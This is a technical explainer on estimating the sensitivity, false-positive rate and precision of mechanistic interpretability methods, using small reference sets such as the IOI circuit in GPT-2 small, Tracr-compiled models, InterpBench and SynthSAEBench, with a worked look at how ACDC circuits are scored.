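# Estimating False Positives and Sensitivity of Interpretability Claims with Small Reference Sets

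## Interpretability claims and their error rates

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the computations inside it. Researchers in this field make claims such as that a certain component takes part in a behaviour, or that it does a certain job. These claims can be false, and the methods that produce them can miss parts of a mechanism. One way to estimate how often these errors occur is to run a method on a network in which someone has already worked out a mechanism, then count how much of that mechanism the method finds and how much it reports that is not in it. The mechanisms that researchers treat as known for this purpose make up the reference set. Reference sets are small because few networks contain a mechanism that anyone has traced from end to end. One of the most used describes how a single small language model chooses between two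 names.

### Components, features and patching

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, at each token position. In each layer, attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) read from the stream and add their output to it. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to every position up to its own and copies over a transformed version of the information at the heavily weighted ones. MLPs transform the information at each position separately. Because every component adds to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything the components have added so far. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives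 this additivity as the reason one can ask what a single component contributed. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the last position into a raw score, or logit, for every token that might come next.

A model can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are its components, with an edge from each component to any later one that reads its output. A circuit is the subgraph of components and connections said to produce one behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits, and tested it on a graph of GPT-2 small with about 32,000 edges. GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

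Heads and MLP layers are coarse units, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are directions in the space of activations (the numbers a component produces on a given input) that are each supposed to represent one concept. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that takes an activation vector h, computes a long list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as h ≈ Dz. Each column of the dictionary D is one direction, and D has several times more columns than h has entries. Standard training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which keeps most of them at zero. Training doesn't label the columns, so a person or another model looks at the passages on which a column is most active and writes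 a description, which is a claim that may be false.

Researchers usually use activation patching to test whether a component matters. It requires two prompts, a clean one that triggers the behaviour and a similar, corrupted one that lacks the information the behaviour depends on.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record a score for the behaviour.
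3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one.
4. Subtract the new score from the old.

If the clean score is 3.5 and patching one head lowers it to 2.5, that head's effect is 1.0. Path patching refines this method by overwriting only what a component sends along chosen connections, which separates its direct effect on a later component from effects that pass through other heads. Knockout, or ablation, is a cruder method that replaces an activation with zero or with its average over many prompts.

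### The indirect-object-identification circuit

The standing example here is indirect object identification (IOI), a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Wang, Variengien and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple solution is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They scored the model by the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject, here John. Over 100,000 generated sentences, the mean difference was 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses IOI as a test bed, partly because GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong. The model's accuracy in that study was 79.7%, but this is a different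 measure from the comparison of two names.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output and found 26 attention heads in seven classes. Heads are usually written as layer.head, with both numbered from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

| Class | Heads | What the heads are said to do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the subject's name onto the token that follows its first mention |
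| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0, (0.10) | At the subject's second mention, attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9, (5.8, 5.9) | Supply the same signal by another route, using the output of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from the repeated name |
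| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are knocked out |

Wang and colleagues call the three heads in parentheses "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are less clear. The total of 26 includes these three heads.

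They then tested the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how well it does the task on its own. They replaced every head outside the circuit with that head's average over sentences containing three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. The logit difference changed by 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They left the MLP layers untouched, although the model cannot do the task at all when every MLP after the first layer is knocked out.

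### What kind of thing is being claimed

The IOI work contains three kinds of claims, and one kind can be wrong even if the others are right. The simplest is a membership claim, which states whether a component is part of the mechanism, for example that head 9.9 is and head 9.1 is not. A patching experiment provides direct evidence about this kind of claim.

A claim of function goes further by stating what the component does. The evidence is good for the name movers. Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the duplicate-token heads, they checked attention patterns on random tokens but lacked the time to check the weights that would show how the heads detect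 a repetition. Head 9.7, classed as a backup name mover, attends to the subject's second mention and writes negatively, so it may well belong in the circuit but be mislabeled. Conmy and colleagues also separate the two kinds of claim, treating finding the subgraph as one step and explaining its nodes as a later one.

A claim can also describe a whole mechanism, for example that these heads, connected in this way, carry out the find, discard and output procedure, and that this is how the model does the task. Such a claim can be wrong even if every head on the list matters and every label is right, because a second route may do part of the task. The IOI study found something similar. Knocking out all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5% because other heads compensated, which revealed the backup name movers.

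The type of claim determines what can be counted. For membership claims about GPT-2 small, the candidates are its 144 attention heads, so we can count how many the method correctly left out. We can't do this for function claims, because a head could have indefinitely many functions. A claim about a whole mechanism gives one verdict, however many parts the mechanism has.

### Four rates from one table

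Errors are easiest to count for claims about membership. Suppose the 26 heads make up the whole mechanism and the model's other 118 heads play no part in it. A method examines all 144 heads and flags 30, of which 20 are in the mechanism.

| | Really part of the mechanism | Not part of it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method claims it | 20 true positives (TP) | 10 false positives (FP) | 30 |
| Method does not claim it | 6 false negatives (FN) | 108 true negatives (TN) | 114 |
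| Total | 26 | 118 | 144 |

Four rates follow from these cells.

| Rate | Formula | Here | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall, true-positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | 20/26 = 77% | Share of the real parts that the method finds |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10/118 = 8.5% | Share of the parts outside the mechanism that it wrongly flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 20/30 = 67% | Share of its claims that are true |
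| False-discovery proportion | FP / (TP + FP) | 10/30 = 33% | Share of its claims that are false |

Precision and the false-discovery proportion add up to one, and both are undefined for a method that makes no claims. Sensitivity means little on its own, because a method that flags all 144 heads has a sensitivity of 100% but also a false-positive rate of 100% and a precision of 18%.

The false-positive rate and the false-discovery proportion are easy to confuse, since both have the ten false positives on top. Their denominators differ. The false-positive rate divides by everything that is not in the mechanism, the false-discovery proportion by everything the method claimed. In the example they are 8.5% and 33%, and the gap grows as the mechanism becomes a smaller part of the whole. With N₁ real parts and N₀ others,

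false-discovery proportion = (false-positive rate × N₀) / (false-positive rate × N₀ + sensitivity × N₁).

Suppose 100 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small form a mechanism, and a method finds 80 of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. One per cent of the remaining 31,900 edges is 319, so the method claims 399 edges and about 80% of its claims are false. The false-positive rate alone would therefore mislead a reader about how far to trust any single claim. Conmy and colleagues score each edge as in or out of the circuit, and use the false-positive rate to test whether a method avoids components that take no part in the behaviour. That is a fair test of the method, but a reader assessing a claimed edge needs the false-discovery proportion, which is the share of claims that are false.

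The false-positive rate also depends on how finely one divides the model. The 26 heads are 18% of all heads, but Wang and colleagues report that their circuit makes up 1.1% of the pairs of heads and token positions, which implies roughly 2,400 pairs. If each of the ten wrongly flagged heads counts as one wrong pair, the false-positive rate falls from 8.5% to about 0.4%, even though the method made the same mistakes. Precision does not change if each correct claim also counts as one pair.

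### Where the truth column comes from

Nobody knows which heads are part of the mechanism in a network trained in the ordinary way, although the arithmetic assumed that someone does. Training adjusted the weights until the model predicted text well, and no specification describes the resulting computation. The list of 26 heads came from patching experiments and decisions about where to stop. Wang and colleagues kept eight backup name movers because those had an effect above 2% after the knockout, a selection they call arbitrary. The total also varies, since the abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the website of ICLR, the conference that accepted it, gives 28 heads.

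Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the negative, backup and fuzzy heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. Judged by this measure of faithfulness alone, there would be no reason to include the other 13 heads. A completeness test did distinguish the two circuits. It knocks out the same heads in a circuit and in the whole model, then checks whether they still behave alike. The 26-head circuit passed and the naive one failed when the heads were chosen at random or a whole class at a time. Testing every subset of the 26 heads would take about 67 million knockouts, but a search for the worst sets found some on which the 26-head circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original score. The longer list is therefore better supported, but probably still incomplete.

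The choice of intervention also matters. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results in which changing how the rest of the model was ablated reversed the ranking of discovery methods. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth, since several mechanisms can fit the same behaviour. When counting errors, researchers can partly avoid this problem by fixing the model, the prompts, the intervention and the smallest effect that counts. This gives "part of the mechanism" a definite meaning, but they may still not know which parts meet that definition.

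A reference set therefore stands in for the truth. The column "really part of the mechanism" becomes "listed", and "not part of it" becomes "unlisted". The same formulas now give apparent sensitivity and apparent precision, which equal the true values if the list is complete and correct. When a method flags an unlisted head, that head counts as a false positive, though it may be a real part of the mechanism that the compilers of the list missed. The IOI list covers only attention heads, so claims about MLP layers can't be scored against it and shouldn't be counted as errors.

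### Parts of a mechanism and whole mechanisms

Sensitivity can mean the share of one mechanism's parts that a method finds, as in the example above (20 heads out of 26), or the share of mechanisms that it finds at all. A person who wants to use the method on a new model may care more about the second. The two can differ. If a reference set holds three mechanisms with 26, 8 and 6 parts, and a method finds 24, 2 and 0 of them, it finds 92% of the first mechanism's parts but misses the third mechanism entirely.

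| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| All parts pooled | 26/40 = 65% |
| Average of the three mechanisms' own sensitivities (92%, 25%, 0%) | 39% |
| Mechanisms with at least half their parts found | 1/3 = 33% |

All three figures correctly describe the same result. The pooled figure is the highest because the largest mechanism supplies most of the parts and the method does well on it. More parts can't make up for a lack of mechanisms. The heads of one circuit share a model, a task and a set of prompts, so a method that suits the task will tend to find many of them together. A reference set that holds only the IOI circuit has 26 heads for estimating the share of parts found, but only one case for estimating the share of mechanisms found.

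## Choosing or building the reference set

An evaluator can get known mechanisms from four sources. The first is the few circuits that researchers have worked out by hand in ordinarily trained models. The evaluator can also build a mechanism by compiling a program into a network's weights, training a network to use a circuit chosen in advance, or generating artificial activations from a fixed list of features. The evaluator can be more certain of the parts of a built mechanism, but the result is less like the models people want to understand.

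### Circuits worked out by hand

Researchers add a component to a hand-made list after they have intervened on it, seen the output change, and found a description that fits its behaviour. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) collects six such analyses, which fill the first six rows below. The last row comes from *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gives the circuit's size in edges but not the number of functional groups.

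| Circuit | Task | Model | Size | Functional groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | Name the indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-Than | Complete a range of years with a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | Predict the letters of an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured Objects | Name the colour of an object in a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
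| Entity Tracking | Say what a given box contains | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |
| Docstring | Complete the documentation of a Python function | A four-layer transformer without MLPs | 24 edges | – |

The first six rows hold 143 components in 25 groups, but they provide only six cases for estimating the share of mechanisms a method finds, and two of the six are the same task. Entity Tracking supplies 45% of the components. The table isn't exhaustive. For example, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. The list grows slowly because each analysis usually takes several researchers a long time.

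Even the IOI entry depends on who compiled the list. The 18 heads and six groups in the table match Wang and colleagues' list of 26 heads without the eight backup name movers. A method that flagged all 26 heads would have an apparent precision of 100% against the longer list and 69% against the shorter one.

The descriptions in hand-made lists may also be wrong. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary text samples, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. These lists do have the advantage of describing models that nobody built for the test.

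### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the mechanism is known without having to be discovered. The programmer writes in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. A select operation and an aggregate operation together act like an attention head. Select marks which positions each position should read from, and aggregate averages a value over the marked positions.

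Their main example computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr compiles a program in six steps.

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node for each operation.
2. List the values that each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite.
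3. Translate the operations separately. Here the first line becomes an MLP, and the other two become one attention head.
4. Assign these blocks to layers so that each block runs after the ones it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, which no other variable can use.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (the tokens, their positions and a constant), and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the input x, a, c, x, these two dimensions take the following values:

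| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, written by the first MLP layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs`, written by the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The model also has an attention layer before these two and an MLP layer after them, because the architecture alternates the two types. Both extra layers do nothing, so the reference set for this model is one MLP and one attention head, which can be identified without an experiment.

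Compiled models are also easy to produce in large numbers. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated a large set and trained another network to recover the programs from the weights. That network reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it wrote were functionally equivalent to the originals. Compiled weights are evidently very regular, so a method may succeed on them for reasons that don't apply to ordinary models.

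Lindner and colleagues list several ways compiled models are unrealistic. Each variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks seem to fit more features into the residual stream than it has dimensions (superposition). A compiled head either attends to a position or ignores it. RASP programs also produce one definite output, while circuits in language models often just raise or lower the probability of some tokens. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat a test on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

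They tried to make the models more realistic by squeezing the residual stream into fewer dimensions with a learned projection. The example program worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting program also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 means the same direction. The compressed model seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled one had a separate dimension for each possible position. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly, which made it a less certain reference for checking interpretability claims.

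### Networks trained to use a chosen circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built semi-synthetic models, which are networks trained to implement a circuit chosen in advance. They wanted models more natural than Tracr's compiled ones, in which most weights and activations are zero. They used each compiled model as a specification and trained a new transformer to compute the same things in the same places.

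They first map each component of the compiled model to one in the same layer of the new model. The new model has up to four heads per layer, while a compiled model usually has one or two, so some heads are left over. Training then uses three losses:

- **Behaviour loss:** run the new model normally and penalise wrong answers.
- **Interchange loss:** patch a mapped component in both models with its activation from a second input, and penalise any difference between their outputs.
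- **Strictness loss:** patch an unmapped component of the new model in the same way, and penalise any departure from the correct answer.

Suppose the first input is x, a, c, x and the second is a, x, x, c. Patching the MLP that computes `is_x` makes the compiled model use the second input's values, 0, 1, 1, 0, so it outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The new model must give the same wrong answer. If the trainer patches a spare head instead, the output must remain 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

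The strictness loss was new. An earlier version of the method, interchange intervention training, never patched the unmapped components, so nothing stopped them from affecting the output. When Gupta and colleagues trained models that way, several components outside the circuit did affect it.

InterpBench contains 86 models, of which 85 implement RASP programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit with three heads. The 16 main models were trained until the patched outputs were right on every validation example. For most of the later models, a random selection of unmapped components was patched at once, because otherwise a spare component can learn to compensate when another is patched, much as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

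These circuits are very small. Khan and colleagues added role labels to 84 of them and counted 163 components, an average of 1.94 per circuit. On a circuit with two components, a method's sensitivity can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Counting edges makes the circuits look larger. Geng and colleagues used ten of the bigger ones and counted between 72 and 587 edges in each. They included every outgoing connection of each listed component because the benchmark's own edge lists can leave out contributions the model depends on. The extra edges don't provide more independent evidence, since they follow from a short list of components.

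Gupta and colleagues checked realism by comparing each model's weight distribution with that of a network trained normally on the same task. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. On the fraction-of-x task, the divergence was 0.16 for the semi-synthetic model and 6.87 for the compiled one. They also ran ACDC, the automatic circuit-finding method, on models of each type and removed the components it rejected at various thresholds. Averaged over five tasks, the resulting accuracies correlated with those of normally trained models at 0.80 for semi-synthetic models and 0.57 for compiled ones. The correlation was 0.86 for models trained without the strictness loss, which may mean that strictness slightly reduces realism, though they consider the difference too small to support a claim.

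"Normally trained" here means trained on the same small task, so the comparison does not show that a semi-synthetic model resembles a language model, which does many things at once. Researchers still use the collection as a standard test. For example, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a new circuit-finding method on 16 of the collection's synthetic tasks and IOI.

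### Artificial activations with known features

InterpBench is a poor test for sparse autoencoders because each model does one task and has too few features to need superposition. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) instead generates activation vectors from predefined features, without a network.

The standard version has 16,384 features, each a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. They draw the directions at random, then adjust them by gradient descent to reduce overlap. There are about 21 times as many features as dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. The absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15.

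The generator makes one activation vector as follows.

1. Draw a Gaussian random number for every feature. The numbers are correlated because each combines 25 shared random factors with some noise of its own.
2. Switch on the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds. For a feature that should be active in 2% of samples, the threshold is 2.05.
3. Draw a strength for each active feature, with a mean between 4 and 5.
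4. Apply the hierarchy. A child feature stays on only if its parent is on, and if several children of one parent are on, the generator keeps one at random. It also scales the child's strength with the parent's.
5. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength and add up the results, plus a constant vector.

The activation is a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero if the feature is off), and b is a constant. The evaluator knows every term, and so knows exactly which features are present in a sample.

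The hierarchy imitates how "golden retriever" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". It has 128 trees, each with three levels below the root, and every parent has four children. Each tree therefore has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features, for a total of 10,880, and the other 5,504 features belong to no tree. The generator switches off children whose parents are off. This alone would make the children too rare, so the generator also raises their initial probability. If a child should be active in 2% of samples and its parent is active in 10%, the child's initial probability becomes 20%, plus an allowance for competition with its siblings.

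The base probabilities range from 40% for the most common features down to 0.05%, and an average sample has about 34 active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing autoencoders with 4,096 columns, because autoencoders trained on language models probably also have fewer columns than the model has features. If each column can match only one feature, such an autoencoder can find at most 25% of the 16,384 features. An evaluator who reports sensitivity over all the features should state this limit.

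It is still uncertain whether features in real models behave like this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or the right amount of correlation and hierarchy. The benchmark also assumes that every feature is a single direction, which may be false for some concepts.

### Whether results carry over to ordinary models

Evaluators usually want to know which method will work best on an ordinary model, so a ranking on built models is useful only if it carries over. There is little direct evidence that it does.

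Comparisons of subnetwork probing and ACDC gave different results on hand-analysed and semi-synthetic models. Subnetwork probing finds a circuit by using gradients to learn which components to keep, while ACDC removes edges one at a time and measures the effect. Conmy and colleagues found the two about equally good on hand-analysed circuits, but Gupta and colleagues found ACDC clearly better on the semi-synthetic models in InterpBench (p ≈ 0.0004). Perhaps the hand-analysed circuits were too few, or too inaccurately described, to reveal a real difference. But the semi-synthetic models also had unusually small gradients, possibly because they were trained to perfection, which could have put subnetwork probing at a disadvantage. Small gradients can't be the whole explanation, since another gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC.

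Gupta and colleagues argue that if a method can't find the circuits in such simple models, it won't give faithful results on large ones. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious about compiled models, since some methods might depend on properties that only real models have. The small gradients are a plausible example of this. A failure on a built model is strong evidence against a method only after the evaluator has ruled out the model's construction as the cause.

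The evidence is more encouraging for sparse autoencoders. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that several patterns seen on language models also appear on their artificial data. For instance, the design that is best at recovering features is relatively poor at reconstructing activations in both settings. They conclude that results on the benchmark transfer to language models. However, these patterns were already known when the benchmark was published, and reproducing them is weaker evidence than correctly predicting a new one.

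Geng and colleagues tested faithfulness as a scoring measure on both ordinary and built models. They edited the reference circuits to make pairs of equal size, then checked how often faithfulness was higher for the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts. With activations from other prompts as replacements, this happened in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs across four hand-analysed tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% across ten InterpBench tasks. The fault appears in both settings, but the rate on any one built model is a poor guide to the rate on an ordinary model.

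One way to test whether results on built models carry over to ordinary ones would be to rank the same methods on both and compare the rankings. However, the ranking on ordinary models would have to use hand-made lists of components, so a disagreement could come from errors in those lists. Training a chosen behaviour into a full language model is less artificial, but it doesn't show which components produce the behaviour. It is sensible to use both hand-analysed and built models and report the results separately, because an average would hide the fact that a method does well only on built models.

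### Which parts count as negatives

A false-positive rate also requires a list of negatives, which are parts that are not in the mechanism. The simplest choice is to count every part outside the known mechanism as a negative. For a compiled model, this is correct but makes the test too easy. In the fraction-of-x model, those parts are two layers that do nothing, so even a crude method will reject them. The spare heads in InterpBench provide a harder test because their weights look ordinary.

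In a hand-analysed model, some unlisted parts probably belong to the mechanism. Gupta and colleagues patched the components of GPT-2 small one at a time on 10,000 IOI prompts and recorded how often the output changed. The average was 2.8% for listed components and 0.9% for unlisted ones, but the two groups overlapped. A quarter of the listed components changed the output 0.8% of the time or less, and 0.8% was the median for the unlisted ones. These figures exclude the first MLP layer, which changed the output 99.9% of the time. The reference circuit that Conmy and colleagues used doesn't include this layer, but counting it as a negative would be a mistake.

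An evaluator can also score a random sample of the unlisted parts, which helps when there are many of them or when checking each one takes an experiment. The sample gives an unbiased estimate of the false-positive rate, but precision has to be corrected for the sampling. In the earlier example with 32,000 edges, the method made 80 true claims and 319 false ones, a precision of 20%. A sample of 100 of the 31,900 negatives will contain about one of the false claims, so precision will appear to be 80/81, or 99%. Each sampled edge represents 31,900/100 = 319 negatives, so multiplying the false positives in the sample by 319 brings the estimate back to about 20%.

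The strictest choice is to count as negatives only the parts that an experiment has shown to be inert, and to leave the other unlisted parts unscored. Suppose patching shows that 90 of the 118 unlisted heads in GPT-2 small have no measurable effect, and a method flags 3 of these and 7 of the other 28. The false-positive rate is 3/90, or 3.3%, compared with 10/118, or 8.5%, when every unlisted head counts as a negative. The lower figure avoids penalizing the method for gaps in the list, but it also leaves out the ambiguous heads, where mistakes are most likely. Readers need both figures, along with the 28 unsettled heads.

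Whether a component is inert depends on the intervention. In InterpBench's main models, patching an unlisted component almost never changes the output. Setting it to zero sometimes does, and in one model this changed the output at least 75% of the time for half of the unlisted components. This can happen despite the strictness loss because an unlisted component may add the same amount to the output on every input. Patching replaces that constant with an identical one, while zeroing removes it. Gupta and colleagues accept that this may mean their circuits are "not entirely true", though many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

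Components that are inert one at a time can also matter together. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the unlisted components at once with their average activations, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. Part of this drop may come from pushing the model into states it never reaches in normal use, but the backup name movers in GPT-2 small show that such joint effects can be real. A test for inertness should therefore also knock out groups of components, including listed components that a backup might replace.

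Negatives are easier to define for artificial activations. If an autoencoder's column is supposed to detect a given feature, every sample in which that feature is off is a negative. About 34 of 16,384 features are active at a time, so 99.8% of feature–sample pairs are negatives. As with edges, a low false-positive rate can therefore occur alongside a high false-discovery proportion. If a feature is present in 0.1% of samples, and a column always detects it but has a false-positive rate of 1%, about 91% of the column's activations would be false positives.

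## Scoring claims about which parts form a circuit

Once an evaluator has a reference circuit and a list of negatives, scoring membership claims takes five steps:

1. Express the claims and the reference as parts of the same graph.
2. Choose the unit to count, either heads or edges.
3. Set the threshold at which the method claims a part, or try a range of thresholds.
4. Count the hits, the misses and the false claims.
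5. Summarise the counts in one or two numbers.

The practice goes back to Conmy and colleagues, who tested ACDC against five known circuits. Three came from language models (IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring) and two from programs compiled with Tracr, one that computes the fraction of x's and one that reverses a list. The choice at each step can change which method looks best.

### How ACDC selects edges

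ACDC starts with the whole model and removes edges one at a time, working backwards from the output. For each edge, it does the following:

1. Replace what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt, leaving all earlier removals in place.
2. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced model.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

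Suppose τ is 0.01 and the divergence is 0.050. Removing one edge raises it to 0.053, so ACDC drops that edge. Removing the next raises it from 0.053 to 0.080, so ACDC keeps that one. The edges left at the end are the claimed circuit. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

This procedure tends to miss redundant parts. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. ACDC tests one head first and drops it because removing it doesn't change the output. The other head is now essential, so ACDC keeps it and recovers only half the mechanism. A similar problem could arise with the backup name movers in GPT-2 small.

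### Turning the reference into edges

Researchers who work out a circuit by hand usually list heads and describe how groups of heads connect. ACDC outputs edges, so Conmy and colleagues had to convert these descriptions into lists of edges. For IOI, they took each pair of groups that Wang and colleagues had described as connected and joined every head in one group to every head in the other. They also added connections to the MLPs. They treated each head's query, key and value inputs separately, because the query and key determine where the head attends and the value determines what it copies. The 26 heads became 1,041 of the graph's 32,923 edges.

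The conversion adds edges that may not have been tested individually. The researchers who found the Docstring circuit had suggested which connections mattered most but lacked the software to test them. Conmy and colleagues turned those suggestions into 37 edges, whereas Geng and colleagues count 24 for the same circuit. For Greater-Than, the manual analysis included every earlier connection to the queries of certain heads. Those connections would have made up more than half the circuit, so Conmy and colleagues kept only the ones from early MLPs.

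Even in models built to contain a known circuit, the number of true edges depends on the conversion rule. Yin and colleagues count between two and eight true edges in each of InterpBench's 16 main models, whereas Geng and colleagues' broader rule gave at least 72 for every circuit they used. A reported edge sensitivity therefore means little unless the evaluator also states the rule.

### Heads or edges

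Subnetwork probing and head importance score for pruning (HISP) select components instead of edges. HISP uses gradients to rank components and keeps the highest-scoring ones. To compare these methods with ACDC, Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two selected components as a claim.

This puts component methods at a disadvantage. In the Docstring model, the eight heads named in the manual analysis have 464 edges in total, but the reference lists only 37. A method that selected exactly those eight heads would have an edge precision of at most 8%, even though it got every head right.

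Choosing to score edges or components can also change how methods rank. On the fraction-of-x program, ACDC and HISP both had an AUC (a summary score explained below) of 0.679 when Conmy and colleagues scored edges. When they scored components, HISP reached 0.909 and ACDC 0.750. It is fairest to score each method on the unit it makes claims about. If two methods use different units, the evaluator can convert both to components, since a list of edges determines a list of components but not the other way round.

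### Sweeping the threshold

When a method scores edges, a more lenient threshold produces more claims. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate across thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a method that separates listed from unlisted edges perfectly and about 0.5 for random guessing. Conmy and colleagues joined their measured points pessimistically, keeping sensitivity flat until the curve reaches the next point.

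They repeated the tests with two kinds of replacement activation, one from corrupted inputs and one set to zero. The methods minimised KL divergence on the language tasks and squared error on the two programs. The table gives the edge AUCs.

| Reference circuit | Listed edges | ACDC, corrupted | ACDC, zero | Subnetwork probing, corrupted | Subnetwork probing, zero | HISP, corrupted | HISP, zero |
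|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.823 | 0.486 | 0.789 | 0.792 |
| Greater-Than | 262 | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.163 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Docstring | 37 | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.428 | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| Fraction of x | 10 | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.679 | 0.679 |
| Reverse a list | 15 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.193 | 0.801 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

ACDC with corrupted activations is the best method on all three language tasks but does badly on list reversal. ACDC with zeros recovers both compiled programs perfectly but is little better than guessing on IOI. An evaluator who tested only compiled programs would choose zeros, which is the wrong choice for the language models. ACDC's results also depend on which measure it is set to preserve. When Conmy and colleagues replaced KL divergence with each task's own score, ACDC's AUC fell from 0.869 to 0.589 on IOI and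 from 0.853 to 0.461 on Greater-Than.

The AUC covers a range of thresholds, but anyone who uses the method on a new model has to pick one. If the evaluator picks the threshold that best matches the reference, the sensitivity and precision will be too optimistic. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had no reference circuit for their task, in which a model copies a token from earlier in a random sequence. They tried 11 values of the threshold τ on a separate control condition, chose one per model using only the circuit's size and its KL divergence from the full model, and kept that value for all the other conditions. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the size of their circuits by a factor of two or three, so the choice greatly affects which circuit is claimed. An evaluator who has a reference could choose the threshold the same way and consult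 the reference only afterwards.

### What "5 of 5" leaves out

Conmy and colleagues report in their abstract that ACDC rediscovered all 5 component types in the Greater-Than circuit. It selected 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and all 68 were in the manual circuit, so its apparent precision is 100%.

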